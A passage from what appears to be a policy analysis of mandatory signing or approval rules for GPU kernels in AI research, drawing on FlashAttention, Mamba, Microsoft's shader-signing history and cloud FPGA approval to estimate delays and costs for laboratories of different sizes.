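The kernel produces the first, a whole-number power of two, by changing a few bits, and approximates the second with a short polynomial. The approximation error is much smaller than the error from rounding to 16 bits, so it hardly affects the result. They also skipped rescaling the running output unless the largest score had risen enough to change the scale by a factor of more than 256.

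An allowlist of binaries would block both tricks until the list was updated. The library of approved operations that Petrie and Aarne describe should accept them immediately, because the kernel still computes attention and its results differ only by rounding. Under trusted-compiler signing, the outcome depends on which compiler is trusted. The researchers wrote version 4 in CuTe DSL, but they inserted some instructions by hand in Nvidia's intermediate language where CuTe DSL had no command for them. An approved CuTe DSL compiler that refused handwritten instructions would have rejected the kernel, but Nvidia's final-stage compiler, which turns the intermediate language into machine code, could have signed it.

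Zadouri and colleagues also include a mode that adds up the gradients in a fixed order, so that repeated runs agree. The blog post *FlashAttention-4* reports that the backward pass in this mode runs at up to 85–90% of its normal speed. Neither side in the dispute over Cankaya's proposal had a figure for how much repeatability slows training. This one partly fills that gap, although it applies to one kernel and not to a whole training run.

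### Who else used the new kernels

Nvidia's engineers began adding techniques from version 4 to cuDNN with releases 9.13 and 9.14, according to the blog post, and the latest cuDNN is about as fast as version 4. A signing rule that slowed the few researchers who released version 4 would therefore also have delayed improvements to the library that Nvidia supplies to everyone.

The comparison with cuDNN also suggests a limit on the loss for ordinary attention. If a rule had allowed only Nvidia's kernels, users would have had cuDNN 9.13 instead of FlashAttention-4, and attention would have taken up to 1.3 times as long. If attention took 20% of running time, the whole model would have taken up to 6% longer. That is just above Petrie and Aarne's 5% ceiling and far below the doubling that comes from having no fused kernel. The true loss could have been larger, because cuDNN 9.13 may already have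 contained some of the researchers' ideas.

Work on Blackwell attention kernels sped up in autumn 2026:

- Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, rewrote the kernel in an extended form of Triton. It was 7.3% faster than version 4 on average across 24 test cases, but 1.5% slower in the forward pass when each token could attend only to earlier ones, which is how language models use attention.
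- *MpFA* (2026), from September, presents kernels for data-centre Blackwell chips that use numbers of only four bits for some of the data. Kernels optimised for Blackwell's consumer cards can't make full use of the data-centre chips, which move data differently.
- *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), also from September, has a single author, who used generative AI for help with the code, the experiments and the writing.
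- In November, Yandex researchers released kernels for training in low precision with *FLAMIA* (2026). Their 4-bit forward kernel started from one that another group, Hao AI Lab, had published with a method called Attn-QAT.

That makes four new designs for one operation on one generation of chips in about three months. The *FLAMIA* kernel builds on earlier kernels. Hao AI Lab built on FlashAttention-4, and Yandex then changed how the resulting kernel rounds its probabilities and computes its exponentials, and added backward kernels. Each step required editing someone else's source code and running the result. Under per-binary approval, each edited kernel would have needed its own signature.

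For ordinary 16-bit attention, the gains from new kernels are clearly shrinking, from severalfold in 2022 to 7.3% in 2026. A regulator could reasonably argue that freezing this one kernel today would sacrifice little performance, but that would hold only until the next chip or number format. Even within Blackwell, the B300 computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, so the best division of work between the two kinds of arithmetic unit is probably different.

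### Methods that needed their own kernel

Better attention kernels speed up a method that already worked. Other researchers have needed a kernel to make a new method practical at all. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, proposed an alternative to attention that reads a text in order and carries forward a small set of numbers, called the state. In simplified form, the state $h_t$ after token $t$ is

$$h_t = A_t\,h_{t-1} + B_t\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\,h_t,$$

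where $x_t$ is the input and $y_t$ the output. Earlier models of this type used the same $A$, $B$ and $C$ for every token, which let them compute the whole sequence at once as a convolution. In Mamba these values depend on the input, so the model can choose what to remember. *Technologies on Effectiveness and Efficiency* (2025), a survey of such models, points out that this choice rules out the earlier shortcut and forces Mamba back to the step-by-step calculation.

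A step-by-step calculation is normally a poor fit for a GPU, since each step seems to need the result of the one before. But two steps can be combined before anyone knows the starting state:

$$h_2 = A_2\,(A_1 h_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2 A_1)\,h_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2),$$

with $b_t = B_t x_t$. The result has the same form as a single step, so the GPU can combine neighbouring steps in parallel, then pairs of pairs, and so on. A text of 8,192 tokens takes about 26 such rounds instead of 8,192 steps. This method is called a parallel scan.

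Memory is still a problem, because ordinary operations would write the state for every token to main memory. With 2,048 channels and 16 state values per channel, the states would take about 537 megabytes per text in each layer, against 34 megabytes for the layer's output. Gu and Dao's kernel keeps the states on the chip and writes only the outputs. They report that this gives the layer the same memory requirements as a Transformer with FlashAttention. Without the kernel, Mamba would have given the same answers, but its competitors would have had a large advantage unrelated to the quality of the idea.

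*2DMamba* (2024) needed a new kernel to extend Mamba to images, including very large images of tissue samples. Each point in an image should be able to depend on its neighbours both above and beside it, but Mamba's kernel uses a one-dimensional scan from an Nvidia library. Applying it to the rows and then to the columns means writing out all the intermediate states again, and scanning even a two-row grid takes two launches and some padding. The 2DMamba kernel instead divides the image into tiles and scans each one in both directions, which keeps memory traffic at the level of the original Mamba. An authority that had approved Mamba's kernel in 2023 would have had to consider a different one a year later.

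DeepSeek wrote its own matrix-multiplication kernels because standard ones didn't handle the number format of its V3 model, released in late December 2024. V3 stored many numbers in eight bits and gave each small block of them its own scaling factor to limit rounding errors. In late February 2025 DeepSeek published the kernels as a library, DeepGEMM, alongside FlashMLA, a library of kernels for its own form of attention. DeepGEMM compiles its kernels at run time (JIT compilation), so DeepSeek released source code rather than a fixed set of binaries that an authority could have signed.

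The same few people appear in many of these examples. Dao is an author of *Mamba* and of every version of FlashAttention, and Shah worked on versions 3 and 4 as well as the 2026 Triton kernel. If a small group writes most of the kernels everyone else depends on, then the average researcher's experience would be a poor guide to how much a signing rule slows research. In a survey, 95% of researchers could report never noticing the rule even if it had badly slowed the other 5%. The 95% would still be affected years later, because they would lack methods that nobody had developed.

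### The argument that existing kernels pick the winners

Some computer scientists think this kind of loss is already happening without any rule. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) argued that modern chips perform best on large, carefully optimised kernels, so engineers concentrate on a few. Researchers then build models from those kernels because everything else is slow. Engineers measure their progress on old benchmarks made up of the same operations, so the favoured kernels get faster still. Adrian Colyer (2019), who summarised the paper on his blog, writes that acceptable speed is so hard to get outside the mainstream that researchers are discouraged from trying.

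Barham and Isard's main example was capsule networks, a design for recognising images whose central operation did not match any existing kernel. Sara Hooker named the general problem in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. She says an idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She points out that researchers had worked out the main ingredients of modern neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became dominant more than 20 years later, only after people adapted graphics chips to run them. Ringlein and colleagues use her phrase to describe language models today.

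None of these papers is about signed kernels, but an allowlist would turn the pattern they describe into a formal restriction. There is also reason to doubt that signing would change much, since the effort of writing a fast kernel already discourages most people. A wait for approval matters more when the kernel took less effort to write. One day is trivial for someone who has spent six months on a kernel, but a serious obstacle for someone whose AI agent wrote one overnight. Kernels written by AI agents are becoming more common.

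Approximate attention offers some evidence for the theory. Before 2022, researchers published many methods that gave up a little accuracy to avoid computing the full table of attention scores. Dao and colleagues observed that many of these methods did much less arithmetic than ordinary attention but were no faster in practice, and that few people adopted them. They blamed this mainly on the methods' neglect of memory traffic, which a better kernel could correct. FlashAttention's success then made it harder for approximate methods to compete. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, concludes that exact attention is now competitive in speed with approximate methods, especially on recent chips.

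There is also evidence against it. In 2022 Dao and colleagues published a kernel for one approximate method, block-sparse attention, which ignores whole blocks of the table. It ran two to four times as fast as their exact kernel and could handle texts of 64,000 tokens. Exact attention nevertheless remained the usual choice in large language models for years afterwards, presumably because developers did not want to give up any quality. Mamba is further evidence, since its inventors wrote the kernel they needed and other people took up the idea.

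The theory is hard to test because nobody records the ideas that researchers drop. An abandoned idea may have been slow, bad or both, and a researcher who gave up after a week of slow runs will not know which.

### What ran well on standard kernels in 2025 and 2026

The table shows whether some prominent recent ideas needed new kernels. This is only a partial test. The examples are not a random sample, so they can show which kinds of work need new kernels but not how often research needs them.

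| Idea | What it changes | New kernel? |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to reason by reinforcement learning, as in DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | The feedback that the model learns from | No |
| Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters, which Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2 (July 2025) | The update step | No |
| Gated attention, from Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) | A filter on attention's output | No |
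| DeepSeek Sparse Attention (September 2025) | Which earlier tokens each token attends to | Yes |
| Kimi Delta Attention (late 2025) | How the model carries information forward | Yes |
| 4-bit attention, as in Attn-QAT and *FLAMIA* (2026) | The number format inside attention | Yes |

Muon shows why some ideas fit so easily. It adjusts the matrix of proposed changes $X$ so that no single direction dominates, and in its simplest form it does this by repeating

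$$X \leftarrow \tfrac{3}{2}X - \tfrac{1}{2}XX^{\top}X.$$

This formula takes only matrix multiplication and addition, which every GPU library already does quickly. The exact alternative, singular value decomposition, runs poorly on GPUs. Hooker might call this an example of the hardware lottery, in which a method succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software. Anyone designing methods under an allowlist would have a strong incentive to look for similar formulas.

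Ideas that change what a model learns from, or add a step before or after attention, tended to run on existing kernels, while those that change how information moves between tokens, or the format of the numbers, tended to need new ones. vLLM is divided in a similar way. According to Ringlein and colleagues, its developers write simpler layers such as normalisation in ordinary PyTorch and let torch.compile produce the kernels, but they use specialised libraries for attention. The pattern is also consistent with Oliaro and colleagues' finding that published models rarely need a new operation.

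An allowlist might still have blocked work marked "no" in the table, because that work may depend on kernels that torch.compile generates. What counts as standard also changes over time. For example, DeepSeek trained R1 with fused attention, which had been a research kernel three years earlier.

### What an approval period would do to a release

Open-source developers now try to have working kernels ready on the day a model comes out. On 29 September 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, the first model with its sparse attention, along with kernels for the new attention. The developers of vLLM and SGLang announced support the same day. DeepSeek replaced the experimental model with V3.2 two months later, on 1 December.

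A one-day approval period would probably have made little difference. DeepSeek could have sent the finished kernels to the authority a day before the announcement, and users would have seen no delay. If it had submitted them on release day, users would have lost one of the 63 days before the next version. With a two-week period, they would have lost 14, more than a fifth of the model's time as the latest version. During the wait, they could still have run the model with ordinary attention by computing all the scores and ignoring the ones that the sparse method would have skipped. The answers should have been the same, but users would have lost the model's main attraction, its lower cost on long texts.

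DeepSeek could also have avoided most of the two-week wait by submitting early, but it would have had to show an unreleased design to an outside authority, possibly a foreign one. The vLLM and SGLang developers would have needed the kernels at least two weeks before the release to submit their own versions. The kernels would also have had to be free of serious bugs, since a correction after the release would have started another two-week wait. Developers can plan for a known delay before a launch much more easily than for a delay to repairs.

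FlashAttention-4 shows how approval delays would affect a kernel that keeps changing. About eight months passed between the first release of its code and the blog post that presented the finished version. That is enough time for about 240 successive approvals if each takes a day, but only 17 if each takes two weeks. Ringlein and colleagues also stress that the main attention libraries are never final, because new algorithms, requirements and chips constantly force changes. In a typical cycle, a user reports a fault, the developers publish a fix, and the user tries it and finds another problem. If each fix needed a two-week approval, three rounds would take six weeks.

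FlashAttention-4 and most Triton kernels are released as source code. Users with different compiler versions can get different binaries from the same source, and approval of one binary would not cover another. Projects would have to distribute approved binaries for every supported chip and setting, or the authority would have to approve source code together with an exact compiler version. Distributing binaries would bring back the long lists of precompiled kernels that FlashAttention-4 made unnecessary.

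Trusted-compiler signing and a record-only rule avoid nearly all of this. Delegated signing would work well inside DeepSeek, but users elsewhere who compiled its kernels themselves would need someone to sign for them.

### Counting custom kernels in published code

The share of research that depends on new kernels is measurable, at least for work that reaches publication. Somebody could draw a random sample of 300 papers with public code from a recent machine-learning conference and sort them into four groups:

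1. The code uses only the precompiled kernels that come with PyTorch or a similar library.
2. The code uses torch.compile or FlexAttention, so the compiler generates new kernels but the researchers wrote none.
3. The code relies on a recent custom kernel from another group, such as Mamba's scan.
4. The repository contains a kernel that the researchers wrote or modified themselves.

A program could do most of the sorting by searching for CUDA files, Triton functions and dependencies on known kernel libraries. A person would then check the doubtful cases, especially repositories that contain a copied kernel but never call it. If 10% of the sample fell into the fourth group, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a rare practice from a common one. Repeating the count for 2022, 2024 and 2026 would show whether AI coding tools are making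 custom kernels more common.

The second and third groups matter as much as the fourth. An allowlist would hinder papers in the second group, but trusted-compiler signing would hardly affect them. Papers in the third group would show how widely each new kernel is used, and so how many projects one delayed release would hold up.

After the count, the investigators should run an experiment on the papers in the third and fourth groups. They would replace each custom kernel with standard operations, check that the results still agreed, and time both versions. The timings would supply the missing slowdown factor $s$ in the earlier formula for extra GPU time, $f\,(s-1)$, and the hours reported in the papers would give a rough value for $f$. Some replacements would run out of memory or take too long to finish, and the investigators should report those separately because their slowdown could not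 be measured.

Published code doesn't show which ideas researchers abandoned. Someone could run a short survey asking researchers whether they had dropped a project in the past year because they couldn't get an operation to run fast enough, and how long they had tried. If many had, the problem that Barham and Isard describe is already serious, and a signing rule would add to it. If almost none had, that would suggest either that existing kernels serve researchers well or that researchers have stopped considering ideas that would need new ones. To find out which, the people running the survey could offer a small group of researchers free help from a kernel engineer and see whether those researchers proposed different projects.

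## What code-signing rules have cost in other areas of computing

Nobody has run AI research under a signing rule, but other programmers have worked under similar rules for years. Microsoft required programs written for graphics chips to be signed before they could run on Windows. It began to relax that rule in 2024, after developers had repeatedly found ways around it. Amazon and Microsoft also inspect the chip designs that customers load onto some of their rented hardware. These companies wanted to prevent faults and attacks, not to govern research, but developers' accounts still show where the delays and extra work came from.

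### How Microsoft approved shaders

A shader is a GPU program like those games use to compute pixel colours. Some shaders, called compute shaders, do general arithmetic and differ little from the kernels in AI software. Windows programs can run shaders through Direct3D 12, Microsoft's programming interface for GPUs. Developers usually write the shader in Microsoft's language, HLSL, and Microsoft's compiler, DXC, turns it into an intermediate format called DXIL. The GPU maker's driver then translates DXIL into machine code for the chip.

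DXC sometimes produces DXIL that breaks the format's rules, so a separate program, the validator, checks its output. If a shader passes, the validator writes a fingerprint of the shader into the file. When a game loads the shader, Direct3D recomputes the fingerprint and rejects the shader if the two don't match. Developers call this "signing", but it involves no private key. Microsoft's *Open Sourcing DXIL Validator Hash* (2024) explains that the company wanted to catch faulty code and never intended the fingerprint as a security feature.

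Microsoft kept the fingerprint formula inside a closed file, dxil.dll, and assumed that any shader with a correct fingerprint had passed the validator. The formula was a slightly altered version of MD5, a public fingerprint formula from 1992. Ordinary MD5 pads the end of a file and then adds the file's length in bits. *INF-0004*, the Microsoft specification that later changed the system, shows that the altered version puts that length at the start of the last block and ends with one more than twice the number of bytes. Anyone who worked this out could approve any shader. Several people worked it out, and their code was on GitHub before Microsoft published its own.

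Microsoft's shader validator, dxil.dll, applied the same checks to shaders from any compiler. *Using the GitHub dxcompiler.dll*, a Microsoft post from about 2017, explains that developers can build a version of DXC with extra features or fixes and still have dxil.dll approve its output. Without that file, the modified compiler's shaders worked in the developer's own tests, but Direct3D reported them as corrupt on a customer's computer. Under a similar rule for GPU kernels, a researcher who patches Triton would not need approval for the patched compiler. Such a rule is possible only because the validator checks whether the code is well formed, as Honeycomb does for AMD kernels, and not what the code is for.

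Microsoft had a stricter arrangement for DXBC, the shader format that came before DXIL. Until July 2021, only Microsoft's compiler, fxc.exe, could sign DXBC, according to Microsoft (2021). Under this form of trusted-compiler signing, a developer whose software could generate DXBC directly had to generate HLSL text instead and pass it through fxc.exe. The rule also affected Microsoft's own engineers, who were building a layer that runs old Direct3D 9 software on Direct3D 12 and had to convert shaders to a newer format while the software was running. To make the layer practical, they released a separate signing tool for everyone.

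### Who paid for the shader rule

Most game developers hardly noticed the rule, because Microsoft's compiler signed their shaders as it compiled them. The rule mainly burdened people who wrote compilers, game engines and development tools.

Some of the difficulty came from how Microsoft distributed dxil.dll, the signing file. Hexops' *Building the DirectX shader compiler better than Microsoft?*, by Emi, who builds the Mach game engine after a day job, reports that Microsoft offered the file for Windows and for Linux on x86 (Intel and AMD) processors. There was no version for macOS or for Linux on Arm processors, so a developer with a Mac could compile a Windows shader but not sign it. An automatic build server running Linux on Arm had the same problem.

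Emi eventually released a version of the compiler that runs on both systems without dxil.dll and produces files byte-for-byte identical to those from a standard Windows machine. To do this, Emi replaced roughly 10,500 lines of build instructions with about 1,000. Much of that effort was unrelated to signing, since Emi's larger complaint was that DXC's build system was a mess. But the closed signing file was still the last obstacle, and work on the open part of the compiler could not have removed it.

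A compulsory rule for kernels could easily repeat this mistake. Many of Nvidia's recent AI servers pair its GPUs with Arm processors that run Linux. If the authority released its signing tool only for x86 machines, researchers on those servers would have no tool for signing their kernels.

Other small projects accepted worse performance to avoid the extra files. Bevy, an open-source game engine, used fxc.exe by default, although its documentation, which Emi quotes, described it as "old, slow and unmaintained". The newer compiler required every game to include two more files, one of which was dxil.dll. Two programs that implement WebGPU, a standard that lets web pages use the GPU, faced the same choice. Emi thinks WebGPU still lacked many newer shader features probably in part because the newer compiler was awkward to use. No one measured how much speed these projects lost. Small AI libraries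 might likewise use only the kernels that come with PyTorch, to avoid maintaining a signing step.

The rule was most awkward for software that changes shaders while it is running. Estébanez, in *D3D12 adventures in shaderland*, describes this problem in Godot, an open-source game engine. Godot's shaders contain specialisation constants, which are settings that the engine fills in shortly before a shader runs. They resemble the block size of a Triton kernel, because the compiler can produce faster code once it knows the value. Direct3D 12 has no such feature, and compiling the shader again for every combination of values would have been slow. Estébanez found a way to compile once and edit the result:

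1. The translator puts a recognisable dummy number wherever a specialisation constant belongs.
2. A new instruction, which the optimiser does not recognise, keeps it from simplifying the dummy number away.
3. The translator records the exact position of each dummy number in the compiled file.
4. When the game needs a particular variant, the engine overwrites the dummy numbers with the real values, and the GPU's driver finishes the optimisation.

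Every edit in the last step changed the fingerprint, so Godot had to validate and sign the shader again. This happened on the player's computer, so every game had to include dxil.dll. Estébanez calls this perhaps the biggest drawback of the method, though he says only that it took "some extra time". A shader with five on/off constants has 32 possible variants, and one with ten has 1,024, although a game would normally use only some of them.

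An autotuner that patched its settings into a finished kernel would face the same problem. Patching would save most of the compile time, but each patched kernel would need a new signature. Godot could at least sign on the player's computer, because there was no key to protect.

### How Microsoft relaxed the rule

Developers always had one official way to run unsigned shaders, which was to put Windows into developer mode and switch on a Direct3D feature for experimental shaders. Microsoft also used this exemption for new shader features. Emi reports that Microsoft left the signing library out of the Shader Model 6.8 preview, so developers could try the new features on their own machines but could not distribute games that used them.

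The exemption soon became a permanent workaround. Natalie (2020), a Microsoft developer, avoided the company's signing step in *d3d12*, a change to the open-source graphics library Mesa. The change turned on the experimental feature for everyone who used Mesa's Direct3D driver in Windows' built-in Linux system, so unsigned shaders ran normally and Mesa no longer needed a Linux copy of the signing library.

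By 2024 Microsoft's compiler team accepted that getting round the validator was "commonplace". *INF-0004* lists several legitimate reasons. Some developers wanted to build the compiler as one file so that it started faster, and others wanted to compile Windows shaders on Linux or macOS. The validator was also too slow for software that translated shaders from another format during a game, and for tools that rewrote shaders to measure their performance. The specification does not quantify the delay. The validator is now open source, as *INF-0005* confirms, so somebody could time it on a few hundred compute shaders and compare the result with Honeycomb's 30 milliseconds or less per AMD kernel.

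In July 2024 Microsoft announced that it would publish the formula and add an official bypass. Godot immediately dropped its need for dxil.dll in the first release candidate of version 4.3, which let developers produce Direct3D 12 games for Windows on Linux, macOS and Android. The bypass arrived in January 2025 with Microsoft's *Agility SDK 1.716.0-preview & 1.615-retail* (2025), and the old behaviour remains the default. To use the bypass, a developer replaces the fingerprint with a fixed value, the byte 01 repeated sixteen times, and Direct3D passes the shader to the driver without checking it. A different value marks shaders that use preview features, which still run only in developer mode.

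Some of Microsoft's outside partners had objected that engineers who write GPU drivers would waste time on bugs caused by invalid shaders. Microsoft responded by adding a check to the debug layer, a mode that developers turn on for testing. By default, the check runs the validator on shaders that use the bypass and reports any errors without blocking the shaders. After about seven years, Microsoft had replaced a rule that blocked unapproved code with a warning to the code's author.

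The case is a poor guide to how much a compulsory rule would burden developers, for two reasons. First, anyone who badly needed to avoid dxil.dll could work out the formula. With a real private key that would have been impossible, so Emi could not have built the Mac version, and the engines and tools that signed their own shaders would have had to stop. Second, many of the complaints were about packaging. If Microsoft had released an open-source validator for every common system in 2017, the rule would probably have annoyed far fewer people, although software that edits shaders at run time would still have had to validate them each time.

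Microsoft could publish a bypass value because developers who skip the validator mostly harm their own products. A regulator that used signatures to prevent forbidden training could not do the same without abandoning the rule.

### Approval of FPGA designs in the cloud

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits a customer can rearrange after manufacture by loading a file called a bitstream. Engineers use FPGAs for tasks such as video conversion, database search and running AI models, and some cloud companies rent them out.

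A hostile customer could load a circuit that damages the chip or spies on other customers. *A Tenant Side Compilation Solution for Cloud FPGA Deployment* (Panoff, Ahmed and colleagues) describes circuits that detect tiny changes in the chip's voltage, which an attacker can use to recover another circuit's encryption keys. Cloud companies therefore check each design before loading it onto the hardware.

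Amazon Web Services (AWS) does not let customers load their own bitstreams onto its FPGAs. According to AWS's *Amazon FPGA Images (AFIs) Guide*, the customer does most of the design work and uploads an almost finished file. AWS then compiles the design, encrypts and signs the resulting image, and gives the customer an ID for loading it. According to the guide, this "can take hours depending on the size of the design", and AWS provides a script that waits for the image and sends an email when it is ready.

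AWS customers have reported very different waits for FPGA images. One reported in about 2020, in the forum question *My FPGA image generation is pending*, that an image took up to half an hour. Another, in *How should I delete afi that is stuck in 'pending'*, described eight images submitted between 24 and 31 August 2022 that were still pending about three weeks later. The customer could not delete them until AWS staff stepped in. A new image, submitted on 6 October, was still pending after nine hours. The customer suspected that a file of about one gigabyte was too large. AWS staff disagreed but gave no other explanation.

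A few forum posts show that a customer has no way to continue when a compulsory approval service fails. They can't establish how often this happens, because people rarely post about an image that arrived on time.

Microsoft published more exact figures for a similar service on the NP-series machines in its Azure cloud. *FPGA attestation for Azure NP-Series VMs (Preview)*, a guide from about 2022, gives attestation times of about 30 minutes for a 300-megabyte file and an hour for a 1.6-gigabyte one. A straight line through those points implies about 23 minutes for any file, plus 23 minutes per gigabyte. Two points are too few to establish a formula, but they suggest that even a small design would take a while to process.

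The waits include the last stage of compilation as well as the checks, so approval alone would take less time. FPGA engineers are also used to waiting, because compiling a large design can take hours anyway. Half an hour is more than 300 times as long as the few seconds Triton takes to compile a kernel. Half-hour waits would add over 22 hours to an adaptive search with 45 successive rounds.

### Refusals and exposed designs

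Besides the time Azure's checks took, customers had to ask Microsoft to authorise their accounts before they could use the service. The check rejected any design that used the card's own network ports, whatever the customer wanted them for, according to Microsoft's *NP series*. When Microsoft moved the service to a newer version of the chip maker's tools, the update added a check that could reject designs that had worked with the previous version. Microsoft said that designs it had already approved would keep working. A kernel rule would need the same protection for old approvals, because otherwise an update to the authority's checker could halt a training run that had not changed.

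In *Where to find FPGA validation file for Azure attestation?*, Wasielewski (2024) asked for a script that the official guide told customers to run but did not link to. A large company might have a contact at Microsoft to ask, but a lone developer had to post the question in public and wait.

Panoff and colleagues were more concerned about secrecy. A cloud company that compiles and checks a design can also copy it. One earlier proposal, TruFPGA, put the compiler inside a sealed part of the provider's processor, where the provider could not see the design, but this made compilation 3.21 times slower. Panoff and colleagues wanted the customer to do the compiling and still prove that the design had passed the provider's checks. Their method works like this:

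1. The customer starts a small program, supplied by the provider, on a computer with a security chip that can confirm nobody has altered the program.
2. The program compiles the design and runs the provider's checks on it.
3. It computes a fingerprint $h$ of the design and a fingerprint $r$ of the list of results. It combines the two by comparing them bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ, an operation written $\oplus$, and sends the provider $c = h \oplus r$ in encrypted form.
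4. The provider knows which results a harmless design should produce, and so can compute the expected fingerprint $r'$. It then calculates

$$c \oplus r' = h \oplus r \oplus r',$$

which equals $h$ only if $r$ and $r'$ are the same.

5. The customer has encrypted the design with $h$ as the key, and then with another key that the provider does not have. A secure component on the FPGA removes both layers. If the provider's value for $h$ is wrong, the decrypted file does not match its fingerprint and the component refuses to load it.

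The provider never sees a readable copy of the design. Panoff and colleagues found that, including compilation, their method took between about a third and 94% as long as the most similar earlier system. They assume that the customer's security chip withstands tampering and that the checks can recognise a harmful circuit.

With a protocol like this, a company such as DeepSeek could get its kernels approved before a launch without showing the code to an outside authority. But Panoff and colleagues want customers to learn as little as possible about the rules, since an attacker who knows them can design around them. A researcher whose kernel failed a check would therefore have to guess what to change.

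Deciding what to check for is the harder problem. A circuit that measures voltage has a recognisable structure, and few customers need one for legitimate work. A kernel used in forbidden training may have no distinctive structure, since the same kernel may also do permitted work.

AWS has kept its requirement, and its guide for the current F2 machines describes the same procedure. Azure's service will end on 31 May 2027, along with the NP series. Microsoft does not blame the checks for the closure. It advises customers to move to GPU machines, where they can run any kernel without submitting it for checks.

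### A signing service for a single developer

The signature on an ordinary Windows application identifies its publisher, and nobody reviews the code. null program's *My brave new code-signing world* (2026), a post on a programming blog, introduces a small tool that signs Windows programs through Microsoft's Azure service. One command can sign several files, and the developer logs in through a browser the first time and again about every 90 days. The author found signing up on Azure's website difficult, and wrote the tool to hide as much of the remaining complexity as possible.

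Daily work could be similar at an AI laboratory with delegated signing. An agent that compiled hundreds of kernels overnight would need a person only to log in, about four times a year.

### How the cases compare with a rule for AI kernels

| | Direct3D 12 shaders | FPGA designs on AWS and Azure | AI kernels under a signing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Intermediate code, before the driver translates it | An almost finished chip design | Depends on the rule; usually the compiled binary |
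| Who approves it | Microsoft's validator, on the developer's or player's own computer | The cloud company | An authority, the laboratory or a compiler |
| Typical wait | Short, but too long for some software that edits shaders during a game | Half an hour to several hours; weeks when the service failed | Milliseconds to days |
| Volume | Often thousands in a large game | Probably a few a day for one team | Hundreds in one search |
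| Code generated at run time | Common in engines and translation layers | Not practical | Normal with Triton and torch.compile |
| Running code without approval | Allowed in developer mode | Possible on a customer's own FPGA card | Undecided |
| Later change | Official bypass since January 2025 | AWS unchanged; Azure's machines close in 2027 | None yet |

Shader signing is the better guide to how a rule would affect large numbers of kernels and code generated at run time. Microsoft's check was automatic and local, the most favourable arrangement for developers, yet it still hindered software that edited shaders while running. The cloud services are a better guide to the effect of putting an outside organisation between the developer and the hardware. Their customers tolerate long waits partly because they submit few designs, whereas an autotuner could submit hundreds of kernels in a day.

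Microsoft approved shaders as intermediate code, so one approved shader worked on Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips and on later generations. A kernel rule that approved Nvidia's intermediate language might also need fewer signatures, because the driver could translate one approved kernel for several generations of GPU. But the authority would have to trust Nvidia's translation, and researchers would still need a signature for each variant and new kernels for some new chips.

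The comparison with AI research fails on developer mode. A game developer could test unsigned shaders for months because the signing rule applied only when the game reached somebody else's computer. Azure's customers can likewise build and test a design on an FPGA card in their own office and submit it for approval when it is ready for the cloud. Both systems require approval after development and before use.

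AI research has no such dividing line. A researcher trains her model on the same machines where she develops the kernels, and a regulator may want to control that training. If developer mode had no limit, a laboratory could do forbidden training in it. If it had a fixed allowance of GPU time, the researcher would need approval to test her idea on a large model.

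## Who would bear the cost

The same signing rule could apply to a laboratory with 100,000 GPUs and a student with four. Some of the work of complying, such as protecting a signing key, passing an audit and learning the procedure, would be the same for both. The rest would grow with the number of kernels each compiles. Large laboratories compile far more kernels than anyone else, but they also have far more money and staff to handle them.

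### An example with three budgets

Suppose that complying costs a group a fixed amount $F$ a year, plus a fee $c$ for each of the $V$ kernel variants it submits. As a share of its yearly compute budget $B$, the cost is

$$\frac{F + cV}{B}.$$

Nobody seems to have published figures for these inputs, so all of them are assumptions. The fixed cost is \$100,000 a year, the fee is \$100 per kernel, and the first two rows of the table give the other inputs.

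| | Frontier laboratory | Small company | University group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget (assumed) | \$10 billion | \$5 million | \$200,000 |
| Kernel variants a year (assumed) | 1 million | 2,000 | 450 |
| Fixed cost, share of budget | 0.001% | 2% | 50% |
| Review fees | \$100 million | \$200,000 | \$45,000 |
| Review fees, share of budget | 1% | 4% | 22.5% |

The fixed cost roughly represents delegated signing, where a group has to qualify for its own key, and the fees represent per-binary approval. Most users would pay little of either under trusted-compiler signing or a record-only rule, because the compiler's developers or the driver would do most of the work.

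Petrie and Aarne's rough cost ceilings were 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% under regulation and 20% with high-level backing. The laboratory's costs stay at or below the lowest ceiling under either form of the rule, while the university group's exceed the highest under both. A fixed cost of \$100,000 is within the 5% ceiling only for budgets of at least \$2 million. At \$100 per kernel, the university group reaches 5% after 100 variants, less than a quarter of the number IBM's tuner tried for one attention workload. Running an agent like *AutoKernel* for seven nights, at 400 experiments a night, would cost the group \$280,000 in fees, more than its whole compute budget.

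The fixed cost would probably be much more than \$100,000 for a large laboratory, but even \$10 million would be only 0.1% of its budget. If a shared service cut the university group's fixed cost to \$5,000, its share of the group's budget would fall from 50% to 2.5%. The price of the simplest acceptable way to comply therefore matters much more to small groups than to large ones.

### Frontier laboratories

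Meta's kernels are the best documented of any large company's, although many serve models that rank advertisements. According to *KernelEvolve*, each hardware platform needs its own versions of thousands of kernel variants. An expert takes two to eight weeks to optimise a version by hand, and new chip generations arrive every 12 to 18 months. Meta's engineers also write kernels in at least five languages, so trusted-compiler signing would require approving several compilers.

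For Meta, a missing kernel can be worse than a slow one, and a kernel waiting for approval would have the same effect as a missing one. If an AI chip has no kernel for one of the steps that prepare a model's input, separate servers may have to do that step. In one example, the extra network traffic added 10 to 20 milliseconds to a request that had to finish within 100.

Large laboratories employ people to do this work. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Software Engineer, Kernel Performance & AI Tooling* lists a salary of \$266,000 to \$445,000 a year plus equity. The engineer would run search loops, debug AI-generated kernels and put the improvements into production. Even the lowest salary in that range is more than the university group's assumed compute budget. Another OpenAI advertisement, *Software Engineer, Inference*, is for work on AMD GPUs, so at least one laboratory would need approvals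 for more than one maker's chips.

Some laboratories already sign code. In 2025 Anthropic described its protections under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter standard for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Staff must cryptographically sign changes to code repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure. The company's software build system verifies signatures, and staff devices run only allowlisted programs. About 5.2% of employees worked in security or related roles.

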